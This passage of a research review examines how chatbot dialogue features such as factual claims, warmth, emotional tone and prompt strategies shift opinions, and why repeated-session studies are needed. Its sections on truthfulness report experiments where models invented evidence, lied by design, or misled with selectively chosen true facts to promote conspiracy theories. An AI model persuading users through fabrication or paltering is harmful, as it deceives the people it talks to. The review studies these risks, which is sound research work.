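# How Dialogue Features Affect Chatbot Persuasion over Repeated Conversations

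## Dialogue features, moderation and repeated interaction

Chatbot persuasion is the use of a conversational computer program to change what people think or do. Today's chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), which learn from huge amounts of text and compose a new reply to each message. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, researchers have tested how well LLMs persuade people on vaccination, conspiracy theories, elections, shopping and charity. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) surveyed this work and found that LLMs often persuade about as well as people do, and sometimes better.

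A single conversation with a chatbot can persuade someone. How persuasive it is varies with its dialogue features, which are properties of the conversation that researchers can measure or vary, such as emotional wording, warmth and information density (the number of checkable factual claims the chatbot makes). Far fewer studies examine repeated conversations with the same chatbot than single conversations, although repeated conversations are closer to ordinary use.

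### What persuasion can change

Noels and colleagues define persuasion as an intentional attempt to shift someone's attitudes, beliefs or behaviour in a chosen direction. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, the psychologists Petty and Cacioppo (1986) define it as any change in attitudes that results from exposure to a communication, whether or not anyone intended it. They use "attitude" to mean a person's general evaluation of something. This wider definition suits chatbots better because a chatbot may change its users' attitudes even if nobody has told it to persuade them.

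Under either definition, researchers have measured rather different things. Suppose a man who opposes a road toll rates his support for it at 30 out of 100 both before and after talking to a chatbot. His measured attitude has not changed, but his conviction, meaning how strongly he still holds his original view, may have fallen from 90 to 70. If a questionnaire then asks how much the conversation changed his opinion, he may answer 50 out of 100, which is self-reported opinion change. He may still vote against the toll, in which case his behaviour has not changed.

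These answers can all be honest. To report a change in his own view, the man has to remember what he used to think and judge what made the difference, and neither is easy. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) report a four-week panel of weekly conversations with four models. They recorded several outcomes separately because a user may find an argument compelling and still stay anchored to the opening position. They treat self-reported change as a subjective sense of having been influenced, and only as weak evidence of lasting belief change. Changing behaviour takes more effort than moving a slider. A meta-analysis they cite found AI communicators about as persuasive as human ones overall, but comparatively weak at changing what people intend to do.

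People's answers to attitude questions drift between two questionnaires even when they haven't talked to a chatbot, so a measured change means little until researchers subtract the change in a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

### Percentage points and standard deviations

A percentage point is the difference between two percentages. In an experiment by Goldstein and colleagues, which Noels and colleagues summarise, 24.4 per cent of people who had read nothing agreed with a propaganda thesis, compared with 43.5 per cent of those who had read an article on it by the model GPT-3. The effect is 19.1 percentage points, but it can also be reported as a relative rise of 78 per cent, which makes the same effect sound four times as large. Researchers who use a 0–100 opinion scale often call one point on that scale a percentage point as well. An effect of 6 then means that the average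 answer moved by 6 points, whether because everyone shifted a little or a few people shifted a lot.

The other common unit is the standard deviation (SD), the typical spread of answers in a sample. Dividing an effect by the SD makes results from a 15-point scale and a 100-point scale comparable. If answers have an SD of 25 points, a shift of 5 points is 0.2 SD. If the answers also follow a bell curve, that shift would move a person from the middle of the control group to about its 58th percentile. The same 5-point shift would be 0.5 SD in a sample of people with more similar views, where the SD is 10 points.

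The standardized effect also depends on which SD is used. Some researchers divide by the SD of the before-to-after changes, which is usually smaller than the SD of opinions. If the before and after measurements correlate at 0.9 and each has an SD of 25, the changes have an SD of about 11, and 5 points equals 0.45 SD.

### When a feature moderates the effect

To say that warmth makes a chatbot more persuasive is to say that warmth is a moderator. Baron and Kenny (1986), in *The Moderator-Mediator Variable Distinction in Social Psychological Research*, define a moderator as a variable that affects the direction or strength of the relation between two others. The usual test is a regression with a product term:

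*Y* = *a* + *bT* + *cM* + *dTM*

Here *Y* is the opinion after the conversation. *T* is 1 for people who talk to a persuasive chatbot and 0 for people who talk to one about something neutral. *M* is 1 if the chatbot is warm and 0 if it is plain. The effect of the persuasive conversation is then *b* + *dM*, so *d* is the amount by which warmth changes it. With invented values of *a* = 50, *b* = 6, *c* = 1 and *d* = 4, the average opinions come out like this:

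| | Plain (*M* = 0) | Warm (*M* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral conversation (*T* = 0) | 50 | 51 |
| Persuasive conversation (*T* = 1) | 56 | 61 |
| Effect of persuasion | 6 | 10 |

Persuasion adds 6 points with a plain chatbot and 10 with a warm one, and *d* is the difference, 4. If the researchers had run only the persuasive conversations, they would have found a 5-point gap between the warm and plain chatbots and attributed all of it to better persuasion, even though 1 of those points comes from warmth alone. If *d* were −8, persuasion would add 6 points with a plain chatbot but subtract 2 with a warm one.

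*M* can also be a quantity, such as the number of factual claims. In that case, *d* is the extra effect per claim, assuming the effect changes linearly with *M*. Baron and Kenny point out that the effect may instead follow a curve or change only at a threshold, and a simple product term can miss both patterns.

Detecting moderation takes a large sample because *d* is a difference between two differences. With an SD of 25 points and 100 people in each of the four cells, its standard error (the typical size of its chance error) is 2 × 25 / √100 = 5 points, which is larger than the 4-point effect to be detected. An 80 per cent chance of detecting that effect at the usual 5 per cent threshold takes about 1,225 people per cell, or 4,900 in all. Measuring opinions beforehand reduces this number, often by a lot. Still, a small experiment that finds no moderation is usually weak evidence that there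 is none.

Baron and Kenny distinguish moderators, which specify when an effect holds, from mediators, which specify how or why it occurs. Trust is a mediator if talking to the chatbot raises trust in it and the added trust then raises agreement, but a moderator if people who trusted AI beforehand shift more than people who did not. To test for mediation, researchers commonly check whether the effect of *T* shrinks when they add the mediator to the regression. The methods article *Establishing a causal chain* argues that experiments are often a better test. In this example, an experiment would vary trust directly and check whether agreement changes as a result.

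Some dialogue features accompany a change of mind without causing it. Suppose 200 wavering people ask a lot of questions, receive 12 factual claims each and move 8 points, while 200 firm people ask few questions, receive 4 claims each and move 2 points. Across all 400, receiving eight more claims is associated with moving six more points, even though extra claims might not have moved anybody in either group. Because the person and the chatbot both shape the conversation, this problem affects every study that counts features in conversations instead of assigning them at random. Traits such as trust or age raise a similar problem. Researchers cannot assign these traits at random, even when they randomise who talks to the chatbot, so a difference in persuasion between more and less trusting people may be due to something other than trust.

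### Turns, follow-ups and sessions

"Repeated" can refer to turns (a turn is one message and its reply), sessions, or waves (rounds of measurement) in this literature. An experiment by Costello and colleagues, again as Noels and colleagues describe it, shows how easily these can be confused. Believers in a conspiracy theory had a single session with GPT-4, lasting three turns. Their belief fell by about a fifth, and the drop was still there in two later waves, ten days and two months after the conversation.

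A single session with many turns can show how a persuader adapts to objections and, if researchers ask for participants' opinions after each reply, when those opinions change. A follow-up shows how much of the change lasts. Only a study with many sessions shows repeated interaction, in which a person returns to the same system remembering the last conversation. Examples are Kumar and colleagues' three-week trial of a friendly companion for mindfulness exercises, the four-week panel already mentioned, and an eight-week field experiment with covert persuasion. Such studies need a control group that answers the same questionnaires on the same dates. Some participants also drop out, quite possibly those who liked the chatbot least.

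The first two designs cannot replace the third. Suppose each weekly session adds *g* = 6 points and a proportion *r* = 0.5 of any accumulated change survives until the next week. The total effect right after each of four sessions would be 6, 9, 10.5 and 11.25 points, approaching a limit of *g*/(1 − *r*) = 12. A one-session experiment estimates *g* and a follow-up estimates *r*, but neither shows whether *g* is still 6 in week four, when the user may be bored with the arguments or may have come to trust the chatbot.

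### Careful weighing, quick cues and social machines

Most of the studies use theories that predate chatbots. The elaboration likelihood model of Petty and Cacioppo describes two routes to persuasion at the ends of a continuum. On the central route, people scrutinise the arguments, which takes both motivation and ability. On the peripheral route, they rely on a simple cue, such as an attractive or expert source. In an experiment by Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), students heard a case for compulsory final exams. Students who might face the exams soon responded to the strength of the arguments, while those for whom the exams were ten years away responded more to whether the speaker was a Princeton professor or a high-school student. According to the model, change by the central route also lasts longer, resists counterargument better and predicts behaviour better.

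The heuristic-systematic model makes a similar distinction. According to Chaiken and Ledgerwood's *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing*, people spend only as much effort as they need to feel as confident in a judgement as they want to be. They first use rules of thumb like "experts know best", and think more carefully if these don't make them confident enough. They can also do both at once. One of Chaiken and Ledgerwood's examples is the rule that longer arguments are stronger, so a chatbot that lists many facts could persuade someone who weighs none of them.

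The model began with Chaiken's (1980) *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*. Students read an interview with a university administrator who either praised or insulted undergraduates and then gave two or six arguments for a proposal. Students who expected to discuss the topic later changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, whether the administrator had praised or insulted undergraduates. Students who did not expect a discussion shifted more when he had praised undergraduates (2.59 points on a 15-point scale) than when he had insulted them (1.18 points). About ten days later, the 2.59-point shift had shrunk to 1.65, while the opinions of students who had expected a discussion had held steady. However, the interaction terms, the *d* of the equation above, were not significant in this experiment (*p* = 0.24 and 0.25), and finding an effect in one group but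 not in another is weak evidence that the groups differ. A second experiment with 80 students did find a significant interaction.

In *Persuasion by a Single Route*, Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) argue that persuasion works through one process rather than two routes. This disagreement matters less for chatbots than it might seem, because a single process can also vary in depth.

Separate research on computers as social actors holds that people apply social rules to machines even when they know they are machines. In *Can computers be teammates?* (Nass, Fogg and Moon, 1996), 56 students ranked items for surviving in a desert and then exchanged views with a computer. Half learned that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer. These students found the computer's information friendlier and better than the others did, and moved their rankings closer to the computer's, although it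 gave everyone identical information. Calling the pair "the blue team" had no effect on its own. Nass and colleagues also report that people rate a computer more favourably when that computer asks for the rating. If a chatbot asks its own users whether it changed their minds, their answers may therefore partly reflect politeness.

*Effects of Message Repetition and Position on Cognitive Response, Recall, and Persuasion* (Cacioppo and Petty, 1979) is the standard reference on repetition itself. People heard the same message one, three or five times in succession. With more repetition, agreement rose and then fell, while counterarguing fell and then rose. The number of arguments people remembered was unrelated to how much they agreed. The usual explanation is that hearing a message a few times helps people recognize the strength of its arguments, but further repetition bores or irritates them.

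Later experiments produced conflicting results on whether repetition makes people evaluate arguments more or less carefully. Claypool, Mackie and colleagues (2004), in *The Effects of Personal Relevance and Repetition on Persuasive Processing*, attributed the conflict to how much the topic mattered to the listener. When it mattered, students distinguished strong arguments from weak ones after three hearings but not after one. When it didn't, the reverse was true. A second experiment with 63 students reproduced the result for the unimportant topic but found no significant improvement with repetition for the important one, so that finding is less certain. These findings all concern the same words repeated within one sitting. A chatbot rephrases its arguments and responds to the user, which should delay boredom and might also weaken the sense of familiarity.

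### What to expect as sessions accumulate

Emotional language can work as a cue or as part of the argument. For users who give the topic little thought, the two-route theories imply a quick gain that mostly fades by the next session. In the arithmetic above, reducing the survival rate from 0.5 to 0.2 lowers the ceiling from 12 points to 7.5. Users who do think about the topic will ask whether the alarm or hope fits the facts, and any change should then last as long as the reasons behind it hold up. Based on the repetition findings, the same appeal made week after week should eventually provoke counterarguments. Under the social-actor view, repeated conversations could instead make appeals more persuasive, if users give more weight to an appeal from a familiar partner than to one from a stranger.

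The effect of weak arguments over repeated conversations should depend on the user. These arguments include logical fallacies, whose reasons do not support their conclusion, whether or not the conclusion is true. People with a stake in the topic should get better at spotting fallacies over the weeks, so using them should hurt the chatbot's persuasiveness more and more. People without a stake should accept more fallacies as the material becomes familiar. Nass and Moon found that people are polite to computers, so users in either group might not point out the flaws, even if they don't believe the argument.

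The theories make different predictions about warmth. If warmth is a liking cue of the kind Chaiken studied, it should help mainly with users who care little about the topic, and its effect should fade between sessions and be about as large in week four as in week one. If users treat the chatbot as a social partner and return its friendliness as they would a person's, a warm chatbot's advantage over a plain one should grow as they get to know it. Stock phrases of sympathy could also lose their effect with repetition, like any other repeated message. In the equation, these three possibilities correspond to *d* staying level, rising or falling, respectively, from one session to the next. Distinguishing them requires a trial that assigns warmth at random and keeps the same people talking to the chatbot for weeks.

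## Experiments that vary how a chatbot argues in one conversation

Assigning a dialogue feature at random avoids the problem of wavering and firm users by spreading both kinds roughly evenly across the groups. Researchers usually vary the feature by changing the prompt, the written instructions a model receives before the conversation starts.

Assigning prompts at random gives strong evidence about the effect of the prompt, but weaker evidence about the feature it names, because a chatbot told to supply facts may also write longer messages, ask fewer questions or sound more certain. This helps explain why some of the results below seem to conflict.

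### Facts and claims

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran the largest experiments of this kind. In three studies, 76,977 adults in the UK talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, talked to the chatbot for two to ten turns (seven turns and nine minutes on average), and rated the statement again. Each persuasive chatbot received one of eight prompts at random. The basic prompt contained only an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Others called for facts and evidence, stories, signs that other people agree, or the style of a parliamentary debate. The "moral reframing" prompt called for tying the position to the user's own values, and the "deep canvassing" prompt for drawing out the user's views at length before arguing. The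 last prompt described all these strategies and let the model choose.

With the basic prompt, a conversation moved opinions by 8.3 points relative to the control group. With the facts-and-evidence prompt, which the researchers call the information prompt, it moved them by 10.6 points, or 27 per cent more. The next-best prompt beat the basic one by only 1.4 points. Moral reframing and deep canvassing, both from research on human campaigning, did significantly worse than using no strategy.

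To see why some prompts persuaded more than others, Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to count the checkable factual claims in about 91,000 conversations. On a sample of 198 messages, its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers. Prompts that produced more claims also tended to persuade more, by about 0.3 points per claim. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with the information prompt and fewer than 10 with the others. The correlation between claims and persuasion across prompts was 0.76, but with only eight prompts the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.05 to 0.99. The researchers randomised the prompts rather than the number of claims, so the 0.3 points may include the effect of anything else that changed along with the claims.

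Another result from the same experiments suggests that the number of claims only partly explains how persuasive a chatbot is. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 candidate replies would persuade a user most, and had the chatbot send that one. Among open-source models, this added 2.3 points of persuasion but only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.3 points each, the extra claims would account for about 0.35 of those 2.3 points, so most of the gain must have come from something else about the chosen replies.

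Accuracy fell as persuasion rose. An automated fact-checker rated 81 per cent of all claims as accurate. For the talkative version of GPT-4o, the share fell from 78 per cent with other prompts to 62 per cent with the information prompt. GPT-4.5's share fell from 70 to 56 per cent in one study and from 82 to 72 per cent in another. In the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted to be the most persuasive, the effect was 15.9 points, and almost 30 per cent of the claims were inaccurate.

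Hackenburg and colleagues' results don't show that false claims persuade better than true ones. Once they took the total number of claims into account, the number of inaccurate ones predicted no additional persuasion. They also instructed one model to make facts up, and it became no more persuasive (−0.7 points, *p* = 0.16). That test was rather weak, though, since the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The simplest reading is that the errors are a by-product of having to produce dozens of facts.

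In these experiments, the 2.3-point gain from the information prompt was larger than the 0.4-point gain from giving the chatbot details about the user, such as initial opinions and demographics. It was smaller than the gain from holding a conversation instead of showing people a single 200-word message, which was 2.9 points with GPT-4o and 3.6 with GPT-4.5.

### A chatbot at human speed

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested the importance of information by slowing the chatbot down. It first compared AI models that had the information prompt with several kinds of human persuader, without telling participants which they were talking to. Ordinary online workers moved opinions by 4.7 points relative to a neutral chat, and the winners of a persuasion tournament moved them by 7.2. The strongest human group, 56 elite debaters including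 four world champions, moved them by 8.3. These debaters chose the issues themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than they did.

Coaching did not close the gap between the debaters and the AI. Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they made 54 per cent more factual claims per conversation. They improved by 1.0 point to 9.7 points, the best human result in the study, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

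The researchers then limited the AI to roughly the debaters' reply length and speed. It wrote about 55 words per reply and took 92 seconds, instead of 294 words in less than a second. Its effect fell by 4.2 points, which put it level with the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −1.7 to 1.6). Conversations had about as many turns as before, so the unconstrained AI's advantage did not come from having more turns.

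The constraint cut the number of factual claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation, but it also changed the length and speed of the messages, so the experiment alone can't show which change mattered. Participants' ratings hint that it was the claims. After talking to the constrained AI, participants gave ratings about 12 points lower for its arguments and for how much they had learned, but only six or seven points lower for enjoyment and feeling understood. In a regression that included both the number of claims and the number of words, claims also had the stronger association with persuasion.

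Each extra claim seems to add less than the one before. At 0.3 points per claim, removing 25 claims would have reduced the AI's persuasive effect by 7.5 points, but the effect fell by 4.2. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore relate persuasion to the logarithm of the number of claims. On that scale, the drop from 37 claims to 12 reduced persuasion by about 2.6 points for each halving. Across 13 groups of human and AI conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasion. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75 per cent, so accuracy again seems to have added little.

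The data fit three explanations for why a larger number of claims would be more persuasive. Each claim might add a little to the persuasive effect. A longer list might also be more likely to include the one fact that matters to a particular person. Or people might take the length of the list as a sign of a strong case, which is the rule of thumb that Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe.

In the levers experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. In the debater experiments, 2,782 people answered again after five to ten months. Among them, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI's effect didn't fade faster than the humans', although the comparison is imprecise because the remaining effects are so small. One might expect faster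 fading under the theories of Petty, Cacioppo and Chaiken, because long, rapid messages leave less room for careful thought.

### The same prompt in other models

If facts persuade, the information prompt should make any model more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested this in two experiments with 19,145 participants and seven models. They compared the information prompt from the levers experiments with a plain request to persuade. The chatbots argued about two American issues, a $15 minimum wage and in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants. The researchers then compared the share of people who took the chatbot's side after the conversation with the share among people who had not talked to a chatbot.

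| Model | Plain prompt (percentage points) | Information prompt (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| *First experiment* | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| Grok 4 | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| *Second experiment* | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Averaged over the models, the information prompt brought no advantage in either experiment. It made both GPT models less persuasive, cutting GPT-5's effect by almost half. Chen and colleagues conclude that it helps Claude and Grok, but the evidence for this is weak. The gains were below one point in the first experiment, with standard errors of more than one point on each estimate, and about three points in the second, with standard errors between two and five. The prompt does not reliably make models more persuasive.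 In the levers experiments, GPT-4.5 and the talkative GPT-4o benefited from it more than an older GPT-4o did, so its effect can change sign even between models from one developer.

The most likely explanation is that a prompt's effect depends on how the model would have argued without it. With the plain prompt, the models mixed facts with appeals to fairness and other values, and GPT-5 often suggested actions, such as calling a state representative. With the information prompt, they cited more sources and numbers but appealed less to values. If a model's usual style already works well, the extra facts may not make up for what they replace. The two sets of experiments also differ in country, outcome measure and number of issues (two versus 707), any of which could matter.

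Chen and colleagues then had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 of the conversations on ten strategies, each on a scale from 1 to 5, and compared the ratings with each person's change of attitude. Calls to action had the strongest positive association, with each extra rating point associated with 0.38 more points of movement on the five-point attitude scale. Explicit sources and numbers had almost no association (0.007), and rebutting the user had a negative one (−0.33).

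These figures may partly reflect how firm or wavering users already were, a problem that random assignment was supposed to solve. A chatbot has more occasion to rebut users who resist and to suggest a phone call to those who are starting to agree. The associations stayed nearly the same when the researchers compared only conversations with the same model and prompt, which rules out differences between models as the source. Differences between users could still explain them, and the researchers warn against a causal reading.

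### Emotional language

Facts can be counted, but emotional language is harder to isolate, as Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2025) show in *Mind What You Ask For*. They had 12 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write emotional or rational arguments on topics such as abortion and the death penalty. They then used a program to measure the percentage of words in categories such as sadness or certainty. Emotional prompts produced more emotional words than rational prompts did, although angry words were more common in the rational texts. Emotional prompts also produced more words related to thinking, including words of insight and certainty.

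The researchers did not measure whether these texts persuaded anyone, and word counts don't measure the quality of reasoning. Their result still matters for experiments because replacing a rational prompt with an emotional one evidently changes several features at once.

Two experiments on charitable giving did measure the effect on people. In *Persuasion in Pixels and Prose* (Genç, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2025), 344 people talked to an optimistic or a pessimistic chatbot that was collecting fictional donations for an animal welfare charity. Before the conversation, participants saw a happy AI-generated picture, a distressing one or none. People trusted the optimistic chatbot more, thought it more competent and felt closer to it, but did not give more. Those who had seen no picture gave more and felt more empathy than the others, so the emotional images seem to have reduced both.

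*The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight chatbot personalities, each optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. The 360 participants, from the EU and the UK, chatted for three minutes with GPT-4o, which took on one of these personalities and represented an invented wildlife charity. About 45 people were assigned to each personality. They then decided how much of a virtual €10 to donate. Donations did not differ significantly between the eight personalities (*p* = 0.07) or between emotional and rational chatbots. Pessimistic chatbots collected slightly more than optimistic ones, a difference of borderline significance (*p* = 0.05).

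After talking to a pessimistic chatbot, participants rated their mood 1.85 points lower on a nine-point scale. They also rated the chatbot 0.22 points lower on trust and 0.37 points lower on competence. Participants rated rational chatbots 0.36 points more competent than emotional ones.

The null result for donations rules out only large effects. With 180 people on each side of a comparison, an experiment has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.3 SD. In the levers experiments, the information prompt raised persuasion by 2.3 points, or about 0.09 SD if opinions there had an SD of 25. If an emotional style had an effect that small on donations, this experiment would probably not have detected it.

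Some of the personalities didn't come across as intended, either. In a separate check with 193 people, 89 per cent correctly recognised the chatbot's optimism or pessimism and 74 per cent its emotional or rational style, but only 59 per cent its level of authority. Just 38 per cent recognised the pessimistic, submissive, rational chatbot as rational.

### Feelings about the speaker and decisions

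In the experiment with eight personalities, people rated the pessimistic chatbots lower on trust and competence than the optimistic ones but gave them at least as much money. This may seem odd, because higher ratings went with larger donations: €0.97 more for each point of trust and €0.92 more for each point of competence. If trust and competence caused those donations, the pessimistic chatbots' ratings, which were 0.22 points lower for trust and 0.37 points lower for competence, should have reduced donations by about €0.55 per person (0.22 × 0.97 + 0.37 × 0.92).

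One possible reason is that pessimism has two opposite effects. It may lower trust, which reduces giving, but it may also put people in a bad mood that they try to relieve by doing something kind. Genç and colleagues suggest this second effect, which psychologists call negative-state relief, but did not test it, and the theory is controversial.

Another explanation is that trusting a chatbot and thinking it competent don't cause much giving. Generous people, or people who love animals, may give more and also rate the charity's chatbot more favorably, whatever its tone. Changing the tone would then change people's ratings without changing their reasons for giving.

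A further reason, suggested by a much larger experiment, is that attitudes and actions can respond to different arguments in different people. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask UK adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of their two experiments, with 9,950 participants, they assigned eight strategies at random. One strategy, "emotional activation", used vivid images and injustice to arouse empathy and outrage. Another was the information prompt, and others asked people to plan when and how they would act, or led them through a series of small commitments.

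Every strategy raised the share of people who signed the petition, by between 16.2 and 23.7 percentage points. Combining all the strategies had the largest effect. The information prompt changed attitudes to the petition more than the other strategies did, but had the smallest effect on signing, at 16.2 points. The small-commitments strategy raised the share by 20.6 points, and the effect of emotional activation was between these two.

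Across the eight strategies, the effect on attitudes hardly correlated with the effect on signing (*r* = 0.18). With only eight data points, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. An earlier experiment by the same team, with 15 conditions, gave a correlation of 0.05, which makes a strong correlation less likely but doesn't rule out a moderate one. A more informative result is that attitudes moved mainly among people who did not yet support the petition, while signatures rose mainly among people who already did. Supporters have little room to agree more, but may not have signed yet.

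### Truthfulness

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot restricted to true statements could still talk people into false beliefs. They ran four studies with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about, rating their belief between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned the chatbot to argue for or against the theory. There was no neutral group, but earlier work with the same method, including the 2024 debunking study, had found almost no change in belief after neutral conversations.

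When the chatbot was allowed to invent evidence, promotion worked about as well as debunking on average. In the first study, a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed raised belief by 13.6 points when promoting and lowered it by 12.1 when debunking. The standard GPT-4o, tested in the second study, raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9, so its safeguards made no noticeable difference. In the first study, however, debunking moved 16 per cent of people by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent for promotion.

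In the third study, Costello and colleagues no longer allowed GPT-4o to invent evidence and told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The share of false claims in its arguments for conspiracies fell from 23 per cent to 6 per cent. Debunking still lowered belief by 11.0 points, but arguing for conspiracies now raised it by only 4.6 points.

Part of this drop came from the roughly 15 per cent of conversations in which the chatbot was supposed to promote a theory but made no attempt to, and often ended up arguing against it. Those conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points. For the overall average to be 4.6, the other 85 per cent must have raised belief by about 7.8. So of the 7.3-point drop from the second study, roughly 4 points came from weaker arguments and 3 from the chatbot's failure to argue its assigned side.

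The researchers recruited the samples for the second and third studies separately, so the comparison between the studies is not randomised. The average age was 59 in one sample and 48 in the other. Still, debunking worked about equally well in both, and it's hard to see why younger people would resist only the arguments in favour of conspiracies. Within the third study, which randomly assigned participants to debunking or promotion, promotion was clearly weaker.

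These results seem to clash with the levers experiments, in which accuracy made little difference to persuasion. The topics may explain why. Someone arguing about a tax or a housing policy can find true facts for either side, but there is little good, true evidence for a false conspiracy theory, and an automated fact-check classed 91 per cent of the theories as false. The number of relevant claims per conversation hardly changed (12.6 before the truth instruction, 12.0 after, averaged over both directions), which suggests that the content of the claims matters as well as their number.

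A chatbot can mislead people with true claims. In the third study, promotion raised belief by 5.1 points even among the conversations with the most accurate claims. The chatbot could pick out suspicious-looking facts and leave out the context that explains them. Checking claims one at a time would not catch this practice, which is known as paltering.

In the fourth study, whether a chatbot misled people on request depended a good deal on the model. The researchers again permitted invented evidence, this time with four newer models. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in conspiracies by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. Persuasion did not rise with the share of false claims, since 89 per cent of Gemini's claims for conspiracies were false, compared with 41 per cent of Claude's. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote conspiracies or argued against them, and it lowered belief by 14.0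 points.

Participants in the fourth study also wrote mock social media posts before and after the conversation. Debunking cut the share who would post in favour of their conspiracy theory by 24 percentage points. Promotion by Claude or Grok raised it by about 9 points, which was not statistically significant, although both had changed private belief substantially. As with the donations and petitions, the size of the effect on belief was a poor guide to the size of the effect on behaviour. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe.

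### From the first session to the tenth

None of these experiments brought people back to the same chatbot to continue an argument. People could take part in the debater experiments several times, but each session within a study dealt with a new issue. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations as a question for future work.

A chatbot that makes 37 claims in one session would need 370 to fill ten sessions on the same issue without repeating itself. If the facts themselves persuade people, the chatbot's effect should shrink as it runs out of good ones. If people respond to the number of claims, restating old facts in new words might work almost as well. Distinguishing these explanations takes more than one session, and ten might be enough.

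Users also have little time to check anything during a single conversation. In the debater experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up (*r* = 0.05). Over several weeks, a user could come across the truth elsewhere. When Costello and colleagues had a second chatbot correct the false claims right after the first study's conversations, belief in the conspiracy theory fell to almost 6 points below where it had started. A person who has seen such a correction may well discount whatever the first chatbot says next.

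People's feelings about a chatbot could also matter more over repeated conversations. In a three-minute chat, a gloomy chatbot can lower people's mood and trust and still get them to donate. But those feelings may affect whether people come back for a second conversation, which a single-session experiment can't measure.

Even a modest loss of persuasiveness from one session to the next would greatly reduce the total effect by the tenth. Suppose a user talks to a chatbot once a month, the first conversation adds 10 points, and, as in the levers follow-up, 40 per cent of any accumulated change survives each month. The total right after the tenth conversation is 16.7 points if every conversation adds 10, but 2.7 if each adds 20 per cent less than the one before.

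## Change of mind from message to message and from one exchange to the next

A chatbot may begin to lose its influence long before a tenth conversation, perhaps within a single sitting. Measuring opinions only before and after a conversation can't show this, so some researchers have asked people for their opinion after every message, and others have had the same chatbot argue about several questions in a row.

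### Belief after every message

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 argued with American adults about claims such as "Social media are making people stupid". Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before the conversation, after each of the chatbot's messages, and at the end. Conversations had four turns, except that the 106 people who discussed a decision of their own, such as whether to leave a stressful job, could go on for up to ten. The chatbot argued for the claim if a person started at 50 or below, and against it otherwise. Its prompt limited it to 300 characters per message and allowed it to lie.

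Suppose a woman starts at 80, so the chatbot argues against the claim. She answers 50, 42, 51 and 52 after each of its four messages in turn, and 52 again in the final questionnaire. A before-and-after study would record only the overall shift of 28 points. It would not show that the first message alone moved her by 30 points, or that she moved back 10 points over the last two messages.

Many real paths had roughly this shape. Moore and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to divide 84 people who had discussed the claim about social media into two groups. The 44 people in one group ended up only about 4 points closer to the chatbot's side. The 40 in the other moved about 44 points, mostly early on, and then drifted partly back. The researchers set the number of groups in advance, and the algorithm would have produced two from almost any data, so these are not necessarily two types of person.

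The drift back could be an early sign of resistance. It could also be noise, since someone who gives an unusually extreme answer after one message tends to give a less extreme one after the next. Moore and colleagues add that repeating a question may encourage people to settle on an answer.

The researchers had GPT-5.1 score each message from 0 to 2 on the three classical means of persuasion, to find out which messages moved people: logos (facts and reasoning), pathos (appeals to emotion) and ethos (building up the speaker's own credibility). Among the 84 people, one SD more pathos in a conversation was associated with about twice the odds of belonging to the group that moved a lot (*p* = 0.04). In a separate group of 32 people, pathos had no association with the amount of movement (*p* = 0.88), but one SD more ethos was associated with about 10 points less movement (*p* = 0.048). In 750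 debates from an earlier experiment by Salvi and colleagues, ethos also had a negative association (*p* = 0.03) and pathos again had none.

The evidence linking boasting about credentials to less persuasion is therefore somewhat stronger than the evidence linking emotion to more persuasion. Neither link is necessarily causal. For example, a chatbot has more reason to talk up its credibility when the user has already expressed doubts.

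### A model of the belief path

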